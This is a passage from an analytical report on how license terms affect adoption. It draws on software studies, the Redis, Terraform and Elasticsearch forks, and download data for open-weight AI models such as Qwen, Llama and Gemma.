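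Only about 40 percent of the projects had complete information, and the main regressions used 15,509 of them. For the 9,257 projects with recorded activity, Lerner and Tirole also compared the number of registered developers. Projects with only highly restrictive licenses averaged 2.7 developers, compared with 3.5 for the others. A gap of about 0.6 remained after they adjusted for topic, audience and several other features. This fits the model, but as the example shows, it doesn't mean copyleft deterred anyone. Lerner and Tirole called the analysis preliminary and suggested studying projects that change their licenses.

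### Effects on users and programmers

Ordinary users have less reason than programmers to worry about hijacking. *Impacts of License Choice and Organizational Sponsorship on User Interest* (Stewart, Ammeter and Maruping, 2006) measured user interest in 138 projects on Freshmeat, a software directory, by counting their subscribers. Projects with nonrestrictive licenses attracted more interest over time, and those that also had a noncommercial sponsor attracted the most. The license had no significant overall effect on development activity, but among projects with a noncommercial sponsor, those with restrictive licenses had less activity.

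Fershtman and Gandal (2007), in *Open source software*, followed 71 SourceForge projects for 18 months and found that contributors wrote much more code on average in projects with less restrictive licenses. Their explanation is that many people join copyleft projects for status. A project publishes a list of its contributors, and someone who mainly wants to be on the list has little reason to write more code than that requires.

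Colazo and Fang viewed copyleft more favorably. They expected it to strengthen programmers' sense of belonging to a movement, because it signals a belief that software should be free. In *Impact of License Choice on Open Source Software Development Activity* (2009), they compared 44 copyleft projects with 18 others over an average of three years. The copyleft projects had more developers, more coding activity and faster development, but their developers were 27 percent more likely to leave. Colazo and Fang had predicted the opposite about departures.

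Popovici (2007), in *The Determinants of Open Source Quality*, measured success by the time taken to fix bugs. The sample was 1,711 bugs from 317 projects that registered on SourceForge in January 2003. At any given time, programmers fixed bugs at a 56 percent higher rate in projects with only GPL-type licenses than in other projects. Adjusting for the project's topic, audience, stage and other features reduced the difference to 30 percent.

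Popovici doubted that the license was the cause. A project leader might foresee difficult bugs and choose a license accordingly, and the available data wouldn't reveal this. The usual remedy is an instrument, which is something that influences the choice of license but affects bug fixing in no other way. Popovici tried two:

- **The project's human language.** Since German and Spanish projects use the GPL more often, language can stand in for part of the license choice. With this instrument, GPL-type projects fixed bugs 39 percent more slowly.
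- **The license of the leader's previous project.** With this instrument, the license had no significant effect.

Neither the test based on language nor the one based on the leader's previous license is fully convincing. Language predicted the license only weakly, and German projects, which used GPL-type licenses more often, fixed bugs slightly faster, which if anything is evidence against the idea that restrictive licenses slow bug fixing. The previous license was a much better predictor, but some leaders may repeatedly start difficult projects and always choose the same license, so slow fixes could reflect the difficulty of the projects rather than the license. Popovici concluded that there was "weak, but hardly convincing" evidence that restrictive licenses slow bug fixing.

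### Why the findings conflict

Some of these results are compatible. A copyleft project could attract more programmers who each write less, and *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) reports that Fershtman and Gandal found this combination. Users and volunteers also want different things, so a permissive license could increase the number of subscribers without bringing in more code.

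Other results do conflict, with copyleft projects having fewer developers in Lerner and Tirole's data but more in Colazo and Fang's. Colazo and Fang's sample was much smaller. Its non-copyleft group had only 18 projects, two of them with proprietary-style licenses, so a few unusually successful projects could change the result. But a larger sample doesn't solve the problem Popovici identified. In all of these studies, project leaders chose their own licenses, and they may have based the choice on factors that also affect success.

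Jahanshahi and colleagues studied license changes on a much larger scale, examining 131 million public software projects, 83 percent of which had no license. They identified about 23,600 that had switched from a permissive license to a restrictive one or the reverse. For each project, they compared the year after it adopted its first license with the year after it adopted its latest.

Projects that switched to more permissive licenses saw a greater increase in use by other software projects than those that switched to more restrictive ones. The effect on development varied by programming language. Python projects grew more after becoming permissive, while C and C++ projects attracted fewer contributors and less new code. C programmers have traditionally favored copyleft, so they may be less receptive to permissive licenses. If the same applies to AI, a license could deter people in one community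 and attract people in another.

Comparing a project with its own past controls for anything about it that stays the same, such as its topic. Jahanshahi and colleagues also consider it an advantage that license changes are deliberate, because the owner has probably thought about the consequences. But an owner who changes the license may also make other changes, such as bringing in a corporate sponsor. The study compares projects that moved to more permissive licenses with projects that moved to more restrictive ones, but not with projects that kept their license, so we can't tell whether permissive terms attracted users or restrictive terms drove them away. Its statistical models explained only 2 to 9 percent of the variation in outcomes.

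### Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis

The best software evidence on switching comes from companies that tightened the license terms of successful products. Open source licenses let anyone copy the last open version and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, compared three products whose new licenses led to forks: Elasticsearch, a search engine; Terraform, which sets up cloud computing systems; and Redis, a database that keeps data in memory for speed.

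| Product | Change of license | Fork | Return to open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Apache 2.0 to SSPL or Elastic License, February 2021 | OpenSearch, Apache 2.0, April 2021 | Added AGPLv3, August 2024 |
| Terraform | MPL 2.0 to Business Source License, August 2023 | OpenTofu, MPL 2.0, August 2023 | None |
| Redis | BSD to RSALv2 or SSPL, March 2024 | Valkey, BSD, March 2024 | Added AGPLv3, May 2025 |

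All three companies objected to other firms profiting from their software. Their new licenses restrict competing businesses but let most other users carry on. Redis's RSALv2 license forbids offering the software's functions to others as a service, according to the law firm Goodwin (2024). The SSPL permits such a service only if the operator publishes the code for the whole service. The AGPLv3, which Elastic and Redis later added, is an ordinary copyleft license that also covers people who run a modified version on a server for others.

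Redis had the clearest loss of programmers. In the year before the license change, 12 people from outside the company each made at least five code contributions, and together they made more than half of all contributions. In the six months after the change, no outsider made five. Most of the 12 moved to Valkey. In its first six months, Valkey had 29 such contributors from ten companies, and 18 of them had worked on Redis before. They came from companies such as Amazon, Alibaba and Huawei, which sell cloud services and so were among the businesses Redis wanted to restrict.

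Elasticsearch and Terraform had few outside programmers to lose, because their owners' employees wrote at least 90 percent of the new code both before and after the license changes. Even so, other companies found people to maintain the forks. Amazon's staff did most of the early work on OpenSearch, the fork of Elasticsearch. None of the 31 main contributors to OpenTofu, the fork of Terraform, had worked on Terraform itself. More than half of OpenTofu's new code came from Spacelift, a company that sells tools for managing both Terraform and OpenTofu.

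Foster measured contributors, not users. Figures on users come mainly from vendors and vary a lot. A survey by the support company OpenLogic found that about half as many people used OpenSearch as Elasticsearch in 2024, more than three years after the fork. Some of the OpenSearch users had probably never used Elasticsearch, so the survey doesn't show how many users left Elasticsearch.

Spacelift's chief executive said that half of the deployments in the company's most relevant data used OpenTofu, the Terraform fork, according to Futuriom's *Fidelity Ditches Terraform for OpenTofu* (2025). Spacelift is the fork's largest contributor, so its customers probably favor OpenTofu more than most users do. *Terraform, OpenTofu and Pulumi* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, cites community surveys that put adoption at around 12 percent in early 2026, with another 27 percent evaluating it. The blogger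 has stayed with Terraform because its new license doesn't prevent anything they do and the fork offers no feature they badly want.

Estimates for Valkey depend even more on who was asked, and when. Percona's *Valkey Emerges as Leading Open Source Alternative to Redis After Relicensing Row* (2024) announced that 83 percent of enterprises had adopted Valkey or were testing it. Percona's underlying survey, *Key-Value Stores*, had only 151 respondents, and Percona helps develop Valkey. A commentator in Computing's *Database dust-up* noted the possible bias but still considered the interest in leaving Redis significant. Redis's marketing chief replied that the license change hadn't bothered most customers.

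Two years later, the software company JetBrains asked users of Django, a framework for building websites, what they used to cache data, and 53 percent said Redis while 7 percent said Valkey. Redgate (2026), which sells database tools, reported notable gains for Redis in a popularity ranking during the first half of 2026. By then Redis was open source again, so some users may have left and come back. Django developers also aren't representative of the large companies that Percona wanted to reach. Still, the gap suggests that many of the organizations testing Valkey in 2024 did not replace Redis with it. Surveys taken just after a license change are probably a better measure of annoyance and curiosity than of how many users will switch.

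Financial results also give little sign of a mass departure. RedMonk (2024) examined four public companies that had adopted more restrictive licenses: MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp (which owns Terraform) and Confluent. Revenue kept growing after the change, at about the same rate as before where earlier figures existed. The companies' valuations moved in different directions. RedMonk disclosed that three of the four were its clients. Steady growth could also hide customer losses if other customers started paying because they could no longer buy the same service from a cloud company. Revenue also doesn't show whether people who used the software for free left.

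Forks are also uncommon. Foster counted about 18 products that companies had moved from open source to more restrictive licenses since 2018. Only the changes by Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis's owner led to lasting forks. Users of the other products could still switch products, but nobody gave them a compatible copy under the old terms. We would overestimate displacement if we looked only at the three famous cases.

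In 2004, XFree86, the software behind the graphical display on many Unix computers, adopted a license that was incompatible with the GPL. Companies and developers backed a fork called X.org, and XFree86 was eventually abandoned. Displacement may have gone further than it did with Terraform because both the developers and the organizations that distributed the software moved to the fork. Most users of such software receive it as part of a larger system and don't choose it themselves.

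The same thing can happen with cloud services, where a license can affect customers who have never read it by changing what their provider offers. Amazon helps maintain Valkey and sells it as a service, so some of its customers may have switched from Redis without having an opinion about Redis's license. Madelyn Olson, an Amazon engineer who helps run Valkey, told The Stack that "most users don't want to navigate the intricacies of LGPL or SSPL", as quoted by cloudmagazin (2026).

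Loosening the terms again may not bring everyone back. Redis's chief executive acknowledged that the restrictive license had hurt the company's relationship with its community. Elastic and Redis both returned to open source within about four years, but by then their forks had maintainers and corporate sponsors. Valkey, a Redis fork, has continued to add features, including some that, according to cloudmagazin, have no real equivalent in Redis 8.

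### Predictions for AI models

Redis's marketing chief made the connection to AI himself. In ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete with Amazon and Google”*, he compared the new terms to Meta's Llama license, which he described as open source unless you are Google or Amazon. If AI models follow the same pattern as software, we should expect the following:

- **Permissive models attract somewhat more use.** This applies especially to people who build other products on a model. The advantage should be modest and vary between communities.
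- **Commercial limits mostly drive away the companies they target.** Cloud companies that host models have the strongest reason to leave and the resources to support an alternative. Most other users should stay unless their supplier changes models for them.
- **Switching depends on what else is available.** A compatible alternative with reliable backers makes leaving easier. Without one, many people will probably accept terms they dislike.
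- **Early surveys overstate switching.** More people will say they are considering an alternative than will actually move to it.

In the formula for harm, the share of users deterred (*d*) should usually be small, but the share of deterred users who then switch (*s*) could be high. The Redis contributors are an extreme example, because nearly all of them stopped contributing and most then moved to the same fork.

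Volunteers may see copyleft as a benefit because it protects their work, but people who only want to use an AI model gain nothing from restrictions on themselves, so they usually prefer looser terms. Lerner and Tirole's model therefore suggests that a developer with a mediocre or little-known AI model might offer a permissive license to win users, while one with an outstanding model could add conditions and still attract them. Restrictively licensed models could then be more popular on average even if every one of them would have had more users under Apache 2.0, so a simple comparison of downloads would not reveal the deterrent effect.

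### Where the analogy breaks down

Copyleft licenses let people use software for any purpose. Under the GPL, the main duties begin when people distribute the program. With few exceptions, SourceForge accepted only projects whose licenses met the open source definition, which rules out use restrictions. The studies based on its data therefore don't show how people react to a clause that forbids medical advice or surveillance. At most, they suggest how people react to the duties that some AI licenses place on those who share a modified model.

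The newer software licenses more closely resemble commercial limits such as the revenue clause in Kimi K3's license. But none of the software studies followed people with harmful intentions, so we can't infer how such people respond to a license from the fact that cloud companies left Redis.

Most of the older research also measures code contributions. Open-weight models rarely depend on volunteer contributions, because the developer trains the model before releasing it. People who fine-tune a model usually publish their own version instead of sending changes back. Stewart and colleagues counted subscribers, and Jahanshahi and colleagues counted downstream projects. Those measures are more relevant to AI than the number of programmers or the speed of bug fixing.

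Forking also works differently for software than for AI models. Amazon built OpenSearch from version 7.10.2 of Elasticsearch, which was still under Apache 2.0. Amazon had the complete source code, so its engineers could fix and extend the software. Valkey, a fork of Redis, appeared eight days after Redis changed its license and could do everything the last open version of Redis could.

When an AI developer puts stricter terms on a new model, people can likewise keep using the previous model under its old license. They can fine-tune it, but this usually won't give it the new model's abilities. Matching those would require training an equivalent model, often without the original training data or code and at great expense. Some groups have trained permissively licensed remakes of restricted models, but most users can't. An earlier release may be good enough for a simple task such as sorting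 emails. For more demanding work, it can fall behind within months, while a three-year-old database may still be adequate.

On the other hand, AI users may not need a fork. Several developers offer open-weight models of similar quality, so a replacement may already exist when a license changes. Switching models doesn't require a company to move its stored data, as switching databases can. But the new model will respond differently to the same prompts, whereas OpenTofu was designed to run existing Terraform configurations without changes. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old model would also have to repeat that work on the new one. It's unclear whether switching is easier or harder overall, and it probably depends on the user.

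The software cases are least informative about what happens after people switch. A fork starts as a copy of the original, so someone who moves from Redis to Valkey can do the same things with Valkey. The relative harm after switching (*r* in the formula) would therefore be close to 1, which we can't assume for two separately trained AI models.

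## Whether downloads move toward permissively licensed models

If restrictive licenses lead users to switch models, downloads should shift toward models with looser terms. The best-known comparison is between Meta's Llama models, which have always come with restrictions, and Alibaba's Qwen models, most of which use the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Qwen now gets several times as many downloads as Llama. But the two families differ in many other ways, so we can learn more from developers who used different licenses for similar models.

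### Qwen overtakes Llama

Lambert and Brand find that Qwen overtook Llama in cumulative Hugging Face downloads in September 2025, with 325.4 million to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million. Developers who build on existing models turned to Qwen earlier. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent.

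On OpenRouter, Llama models handled 37.4 percent of the tokens that went to open models in January 2025. By August their recorded share was zero, but the figures cover only the ten most popular open models each month, so Llama may still have had some use. In January 2026 DeepSeek had the largest share, 31.1 percent, followed by Xiaomi, so Qwen had not taken Llama's place.

The gap in downloads kept growing. In the year up to mid-August, Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for all of Google's models and 227 million for all of Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that number as a six-month total, while CCPIT describes it as cumulative across all platforms, which seems likelier given Hugging Face's count.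 In the same report, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times as many as for Llama. By the end of November, Qwen had more than 170,000, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Llama's monthly downloads didn't fall after Qwen passed it, although Qwen's lead looks like displacement. The Llama family gained about 152 million downloads in the next six months, or 25 million a month, compared with an average of about 15 million a month over the previous 22 months. Part of that increase may not be real, because Lambert and Brand filtered abnormal spikes out of the older data but not the newer data. Still, Hugging Face's figure for Meta in 2026 works out to about 30 million a month, which also gives no sign of a decline.

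Much of Qwen's growth therefore seems to come from market expansion or from extra use by people who also kept using Llama. This doesn't rule out switching. Total downloads of the models that Lambert and Brand track grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, and Llama might have grown much more without Qwen. Some newcomers may have considered Llama, disliked its terms and chosen Qwen instead. They would count as deterred users even though they never used Llama.

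### Other explanations for Qwen's growth

Quality is one alternative explanation. Lambert and Brand used scores from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one on Arena in December 2024, and Chinese models have stayed ahead since. Lambert and Brand argue that even a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because most people choose the best open model by default. The timing fits this explanation well, since Qwen's downloads accelerated over the following year, while Llama's terms were about as strict as when Llama was the most popular family.

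Qwen also comes in many small sizes, and small models account for most downloads. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese-language article on Hugging Face's summer report, reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads among models of known size. Six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot combined. Llama 4, released in 2025, came only in versions with more than 100 billion parameters, so a student with a laptop could not have run it under any license.

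Alibaba has also released models more often than Meta, which released few open models in the year after Llama 4 appeared in April 2025. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* says Alibaba continuously expanded the Qwen family to new sizes and tasks. The analyst firm theCUBE Research attributes Qwen's success to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and generally permissive licenses. All three probably helped, but we can't tell from Qwen's growth how much each contributed.

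Other developers have had much less success with permissive licenses. Qwen's July 2025 models were all under Apache 2.0, and Z.ai's were under MIT (Willison, 2025). Yet Lambert's *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published in Interconnects, called adoption of Z.ai and several other new Chinese entrants "actually quite limited" that year. The Allen Institute for AI and IBM, two American developers that use Apache 2.0, gained only 14.8 million and 8.6 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026.

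The history before Qwen's rise fits the displacement argument even less well. In December 2023, Mistral accounted for 57 percent of new derivatives, thanks to Mistral 7B and Mixtral, both under Apache 2.0. In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3 under a stricter license, with a 700-million-user clause and an acceptable use policy. Developers moved to it anyway, and Meta led in new derivatives during the second half of 2024 and had its largest lead in downloads in early 2025.

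Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's popularity partly to its "permissive license". That license was more restrictive than MIT or Apache 2.0 but much looser than the first LLaMA's, which allowed only research. Their description suggests that many developers saw little practical difference between Llama 3's terms and truly permissive ones.

### Qwen models with stricter licenses

Alibaba released its earliest Qwen models under its own license. With Qwen2, in June 2024, it switched every size except the largest to Apache 2.0. Qwen's share of derivatives grew quickly over the following months, but Lambert and Brand consider the release of Qwen2.5 that September the turning point, and both generations were also better models than their predecessors.

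Qwen2.5 allows a more useful comparison, because Alibaba released similar models under different licenses at the same time. The 3-billion-parameter version has a research license that bars commercial use. The license for the 72-billion version requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request permission. Most other sizes have the Apache 2.0 license. Llama is a suitable comparison group, since Meta applied much the same terms to every size. The table uses Lambert and Brand's cumulative download counts from May 23, 2026, for the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and of Llama 3.1 and 3.2.

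| Parameters | Qwen2.5 license | Qwen2.5 downloads | Llama downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 billion | Apache 2.0 | 175.0 million | 68.6 million |
| 3 billion | Research only | 89.4 million | 42.0 million |
| 7 to 8 billion | Apache 2.0 | 133.8 million | 152.4 million |
| 70 to 72 billion | Permission needed above 100 million users | 6.7 million | 21.6 million |

If many people avoided the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model because of its license, it should have unusually few downloads compared with the sizes just above and below it. It has 58 percent of the average for those two models, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama has only 38 percent of the average for its neighbors, even though all three Llama models have similar terms. Downloads of Qwen2.5's vision models, which handle images as well as text, also don't suggest that many people avoided the restrictive license. The research-only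 3-billion-parameter version had 80 million downloads, compared with 64.6 million for the 7-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0.

The largest Qwen model had relatively few downloads, 5 percent as many as the 7-billion-parameter version, while Llama's 70-billion model had 14 percent as many as the 8-billion one. But Qwen2.5 also came in sizes of 14 and 32 billion, which had 37.6 million and 22.2 million downloads, and Llama 3.1 offered nothing between 8 and 70 billion. Someone who wanted more than 8 billion parameters therefore had to use a much bigger Llama, but could choose a mid-sized Qwen. The clause about 100 million users also affects very few people, so the choice of sizes seems to explain the largest Qwen's low downloads better than the license does.

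Even a ban on commercial use had no visible effect on total downloads. Companies may well have avoided the 3-billion-parameter model, but we couldn't tell from these figures if most of its users are researchers, students and hobbyists, who can all use it within its terms.

### Gemma's move to Apache 2.0

Google made a more complete change with Gemma 4, replacing its own terms and list of prohibited uses with Apache 2.0. *Gemma 4* (2026), an April 2 post on Google's open source blog, announced the change as a way of "expanding the Gemmaverse", Google's name for the models and projects people have built on Gemma.

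Downloads grew much faster after the change, according to Google's own figures. TechCrunch's *Google's Gemma AI models surpass 150M downloads* reported in May 2025 that the total had passed 150 million. The main launch post, also titled *Gemma 4*, put it at more than 400 million. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced on August 20 that it had passed a billion. The monthly averages below are approximate because Google gives only round totals.

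| Period | License of the newest Gemma | Downloads added | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to May 2025 | Google's terms | 150 million | 10 million |
| May 2025 to April 2026 | Google's terms | 250 million | 23 million |
| April to August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | 600 million | 130 million |

On these numbers, downloads grew more than five times as fast after the license change. Hugging Face's count doesn't confirm an increase that large. Between January and mid-August, Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads of all Google's models, including ones much older than Gemma. Even if all of those were Gemma downloads after April 2, at least 180 million of Google's 600 million would have to come from outside that count.

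That is possible, because Hugging Face counts only downloads from its own site and people can also get Gemma elsewhere. But TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* notes that Google has not published its method, named the platforms or broken the total down by model or year. Gus Martins, a Google engineer, said the total excludes copies built into Android and Chrome. If the earlier totals used a different method, part of the apparent acceleration could come from the change in counting.

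We can't tell from Google's figures how many people kept downloading the older versions under the old terms. If those versions had continued at their average pace over the previous eleven months, they would have gained about 107 million downloads between April 2 and August 20, leaving just under 500 million for Gemma 4. But downloads of older models may have slowed once a better one appeared, or sped up with the rest of the market. Lambert and Brand's list for May 2026 includes three older Gemma models with 71.2 million downloads between them. Without matching figures from the start of April, we can't tell how many of those downloads came after the change.

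The number of derivatives might be a better measure of the license's effect, because Apache 2.0 removes the duty to pass on Google's prohibitions with every modified Gemma. Google reported more than 100,000 Gemma variants in both April and August. The rounded figure could hide substantial growth, but Google hasn't reported a jump to match the one in downloads. Hugging Face's figure is lower, at 82,506 derivatives for all of Google's models.

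Gemma 4's new license arrived with a more capable model, so even perfect download counts couldn't separate the effects of the two. Qwen's downloads also rose sharply in 2026 without a comparable license change. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million in February, and Hugging Face's figures imply an average of about 275 million a month up to mid-August. Those two counts probably cover different sets of models, so we can't use them to estimate how much Gemma would have grown without the license change. Someone with daily counts for each model, which Lambert and Brand have collected since July 2025, could at least check whether Gemma 4 did better than Gemma 3 had at the same age, relative to other new models of similar size.

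### DeepSeek and Falcon

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a license that allowed commercial use but banned military applications and other harmful uses, much as a RAIL license does. It released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025 and an updated V3 that March under the MIT license, without the list of forbidden uses.

By May 2026, the original V3 had 16.5 million downloads and the update had 5.2 million, even though the update was the same size, more capable and less restricted. This doesn't mean users prefer restrictions, because the original had three more months to collect downloads, and its page had the simpler name, so tutorials and automated software probably kept using it. But people who objected to the restrictions could have had nearly the same model without them, and there's no sign that many switched.

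R1 had 24.8 million downloads, about 50 percent more than the original V3. The difference in licenses could explain this, but so could R1's fame as the model that brought DeepSeek to the world's attention. On OpenRouter, V3 and R1 together reached 75.6 percent of open-model tokens in June 2025, so the use restrictions on the original V3 had not kept DeepSeek from becoming popular.

Falcon 40B is closer to an ideal test because its license changed while the model stayed the same. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, published the weights in May 2023 under a license that included a 10 percent royalty on commercial users' revenue above $1 million. It switched to Apache 2.0 at the end of that month, when the weights had been public for only about a week. That leaves little earlier use to compare, and interest in a new model changes daily, so it would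 be very hard to separate the effect of the license from the effect of the launch publicity.

Later that year, the institute added restrictions to Falcon 180B, but that model was new and much larger, so it doesn't allow a clean comparison either.

### How downloads divide between licenses

We can get a broader picture by sorting the models in Lambert and Brand's May 2026 list by license. The list gives the ten most-downloaded language models in each of seven size classes. Our restrictive category includes Llama, older Gemma versions, the four Qwen models with stricter terms, the original DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 (which has a modified MIT license), and models built on Llama or a restricted Qwen model.

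| Parameters | Restrictive models in the top ten | Their share of the ten models' downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 2 | 18% |
| 1 to 5 billion | 5 | 39% |
| 7 to 9 billion | 4 | 41% |
| 10 to 50 billion | 3 | 18% |
| 50 to 100 billion | 9 | 82% |
| 100 to 250 billion | 2 | 13% |
| Over 250 billion | 4 | 44% |
| All classes | 29 of 70 | 36% |

In five of the seven classes, restrictive models have a smaller share of downloads than of places in the top ten. That fits the modest advantage for permissive licenses expected from the software research, but the differences are small, and a few very popular models have a large influence. The most-downloaded model on the list is an Apache-licensed Qwen vision model with 206.8 million downloads. Without it, restrictive models' share of downloads would rise from 36 to 39 percent.

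The shares vary a lot between size classes, probably because developers offered different choices in each. Between 50 and 100 billion parameters, only one permissive model made the list, and restrictive models had 82 percent of downloads. People who need a model of that size probably took what was available, since they seem unlikely to care much less about licenses than people who need one twice as large.

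The list also includes only successful models. If a harsh license had made a model fail completely, that model wouldn't appear, and the table would understate the effect. Because the counts are cumulative, they favor older families such as Llama over newer permissive models.

In a larger sample that includes some less popular models, MoClaw's *Hugging Face Hub State 2026* (2026), a company blog post, found that 71.5 percent of the 1,000 most-downloaded models had a permissive license. RedMonk found that more than two thirds of all licensed models on Hugging Face had a license approved by the Open Source Initiative. Permissive and approved licenses aren't identical categories, but popular models don't seem to be much more permissive than other licensed models. These percentages count every model equally, although Hugging Face (2026) reports that 200 models account for about half of all downloads.

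Users also seem willing to give up other kinds of openness. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with publicly available training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. This finding concerns data, not license terms, and partly reflects what developers chose to release. Still, it suggests that most people use better models even when they are less open.

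### Popular models with restrictive licenses

The image generator Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022 under a RAIL license. Longpre and colleagues found that diffusion models like it grew from less than 1 percent of all Hugging Face downloads to about 20 percent within a year. Stable Diffusion has remained popular. A re-uploaded copy of version 1.5 accounted for 2.4 percent of downloads among models added to the site between August 2024 and August 2025, second only to DeepSeek-R1.

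When Stable Diffusion appeared, its best-known competitors, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, were closed services. People who objected to its license had no permissively licensed model of similar quality to use instead. Stable Diffusion's success shows that a model can become popular despite use restrictions, but the restrictions might have driven more users away if a good alternative had existed.

Black Forest Labs released the image generator FLUX.1-dev in August 2024 under a non-commercial license. On the same day, it released FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. A year later, FLUX.1-dev had more derivatives than any other model on Hugging Face, according to the census by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

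People who wanted to modify FLUX therefore mostly chose the restricted version. It generally produces better images and is easier to fine-tune, because the developers had compressed image generation in the faster, Apache-licensed version to a few steps. Most derivatives of image models are small add-ons that teach the model a visual style or a character. Hobbyists make many of these for fun, and a ban on commercial use doesn't affect them. A design agency would have had more reason to choose the Apache version or pay for a commercial license, but a count of derivatives wouldn't show how many did.

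From May 2025 to March 2026, Llama and Gemma each kept about 10 percent of new language model derivatives, according to Lambert and Brand. Both trailed Qwen but were well ahead of every other family, including permissively licensed ones, even though Meta had released little new.

Among the largest models, those with more permissive licenses don't consistently get more early downloads either. On Lambert and Brand's size-adjusted measure, Kimi K2.5, which has a modified MIT license, rose from 1.6 times the level of the tenth-ranked model a week after release to nearly 10 times after three months. GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, both under the ordinary MIT license, stayed below the tenth-ranked model's level throughout. GLM-5, also under the MIT license, reached 20 times that level after a month. GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 come from the same company and have the same license, so their very different results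 suggest that other features of a model usually matter more than its license.

### Permissive models built in response to restrictions

A restrictive license can also change which models exist. Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023 to approved researchers only and barred commercial use. Copies soon leaked, but a company couldn't safely build a product on them. In April, the start-up Together and several research groups published RedPajama, a public reconstruction of LLaMA's training data. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu at the University of California, Berkeley, used it to train OpenLLaMA, which they released under Apache 2.0. In May, the company MosaicML released MPT-7B under the same license. It trained the model from scratch in under ten days for about $200,000 and reported that it matched the quality of the LLaMA model of the same size.

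When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it allowed most companies to use the model commercially. Three versions of Llama 2 still appear in Lambert and Brand's list for 2026, but none of the remakes of the original LLaMA do. The remakes may have helped persuade Meta to loosen its terms, though Meta had other reasons to want companies to use its models. After the change, most people who had wanted a permissively licensed LLaMA apparently accepted Llama 2 with its remaining restrictions.

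This kind of response could make a restriction less effective than the formula for harm implies, because the formula counts only people who leave the restricted model. A permissive remake is also available to people who would never have used the original. If OpenLLaMA had become popular with people who had no access to LLaMA, any harm they caused would also have been an effect of Meta's license. But someone might have trained a similar model anyway. MosaicML sold model training to businesses and would have benefited from a public demonstration even if LLaMA had been free to use.

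Copying the leading models has become much more expensive since 2023, so developers are now less likely to respond to a restricted model by building a direct copy. Instead, companies that were already training models may decide to release them openly. The Decoder, reporting on an analysis by Stanford researchers, gives the example of Baidu. Its chief executive had long argued for closed models, but competition from successful open models with permissive licenses led the company to release its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025.

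Users who dislike a license now have more alternatives than when Stable Diffusion or Llama 3 appeared. Hugging Face found that more than 80 percent of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licenses, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). Restrictions that lost Meta few users in 2024 might lose a developer more today, especially if its model is no better than permissively licensed ones.

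## What companies and developers say about licenses

Download counts don't show why people chose a model. Companies that explain why they use open-weight models mostly mention cost, control over their data and how well the models work. They mention licenses less often, and usually as something that can rule a model out. Licenses can therefore matter a lot to the choice even if they rank low in a survey.

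### How licensing ranks in surveys

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models*, 79 percent of them used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both.

Mozilla's announcement of the results lists cost and privacy as developers' top reasons for choosing a model. It also quotes Álvaro Ruiz Cubero of SlashData, who said that "buyers" were prioritizing licensing terms (31 percent) and ownership (26 percent). The announcement doesn't include the question's wording or define "buyers", so we can't be sure how the 31 percent compares with the answers about cost and privacy.

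Even if nearly a third of developers do put licensing terms first, they may not all want the same terms. Some probably want a permissive license, while others may want a contract that protects them if someone sues over the model's output. Vendors of closed models are more likely to offer that protection. Ruiz Cubero took the figures as a sign of a shift toward control and flexibility, but this was the survey's first edition, so there were no earlier results to compare them with.

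Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) includes a table of ten problems developers have with open models, and none of them is about licensing. Among 1,411 respondents, 27 percent named high computing costs, 26 percent named security, privacy or compliance concerns, and 24 percent named maintenance. Only 17 percent said the models didn't perform well enough.

Developers with a license problem might have chosen the answer about compliance. In South Asia, 39 percent of respondents chose it, compared with only 18 percent in Greater China. Most licenses have the same terms everywhere, so local privacy rules or attitudes to security probably explain more of that difference than licenses do.

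Mozilla also compared developers who had stopped using open models with those who still used them. Compliance concerns were about equally common in both groups, but those who had stopped were more likely to name operational problems. The comparison gives no sign that licenses drive developers away from open models altogether. It also provides little evidence about movement between open models, because someone who chose Qwen over Llama because of the license would still count as an open model user, whether or not they had tried Llama first. Mozilla uses "open" for any model with downloadable weights unless it specifies otherwise, so its adoption figures combine models with permissive and restrictive licenses.

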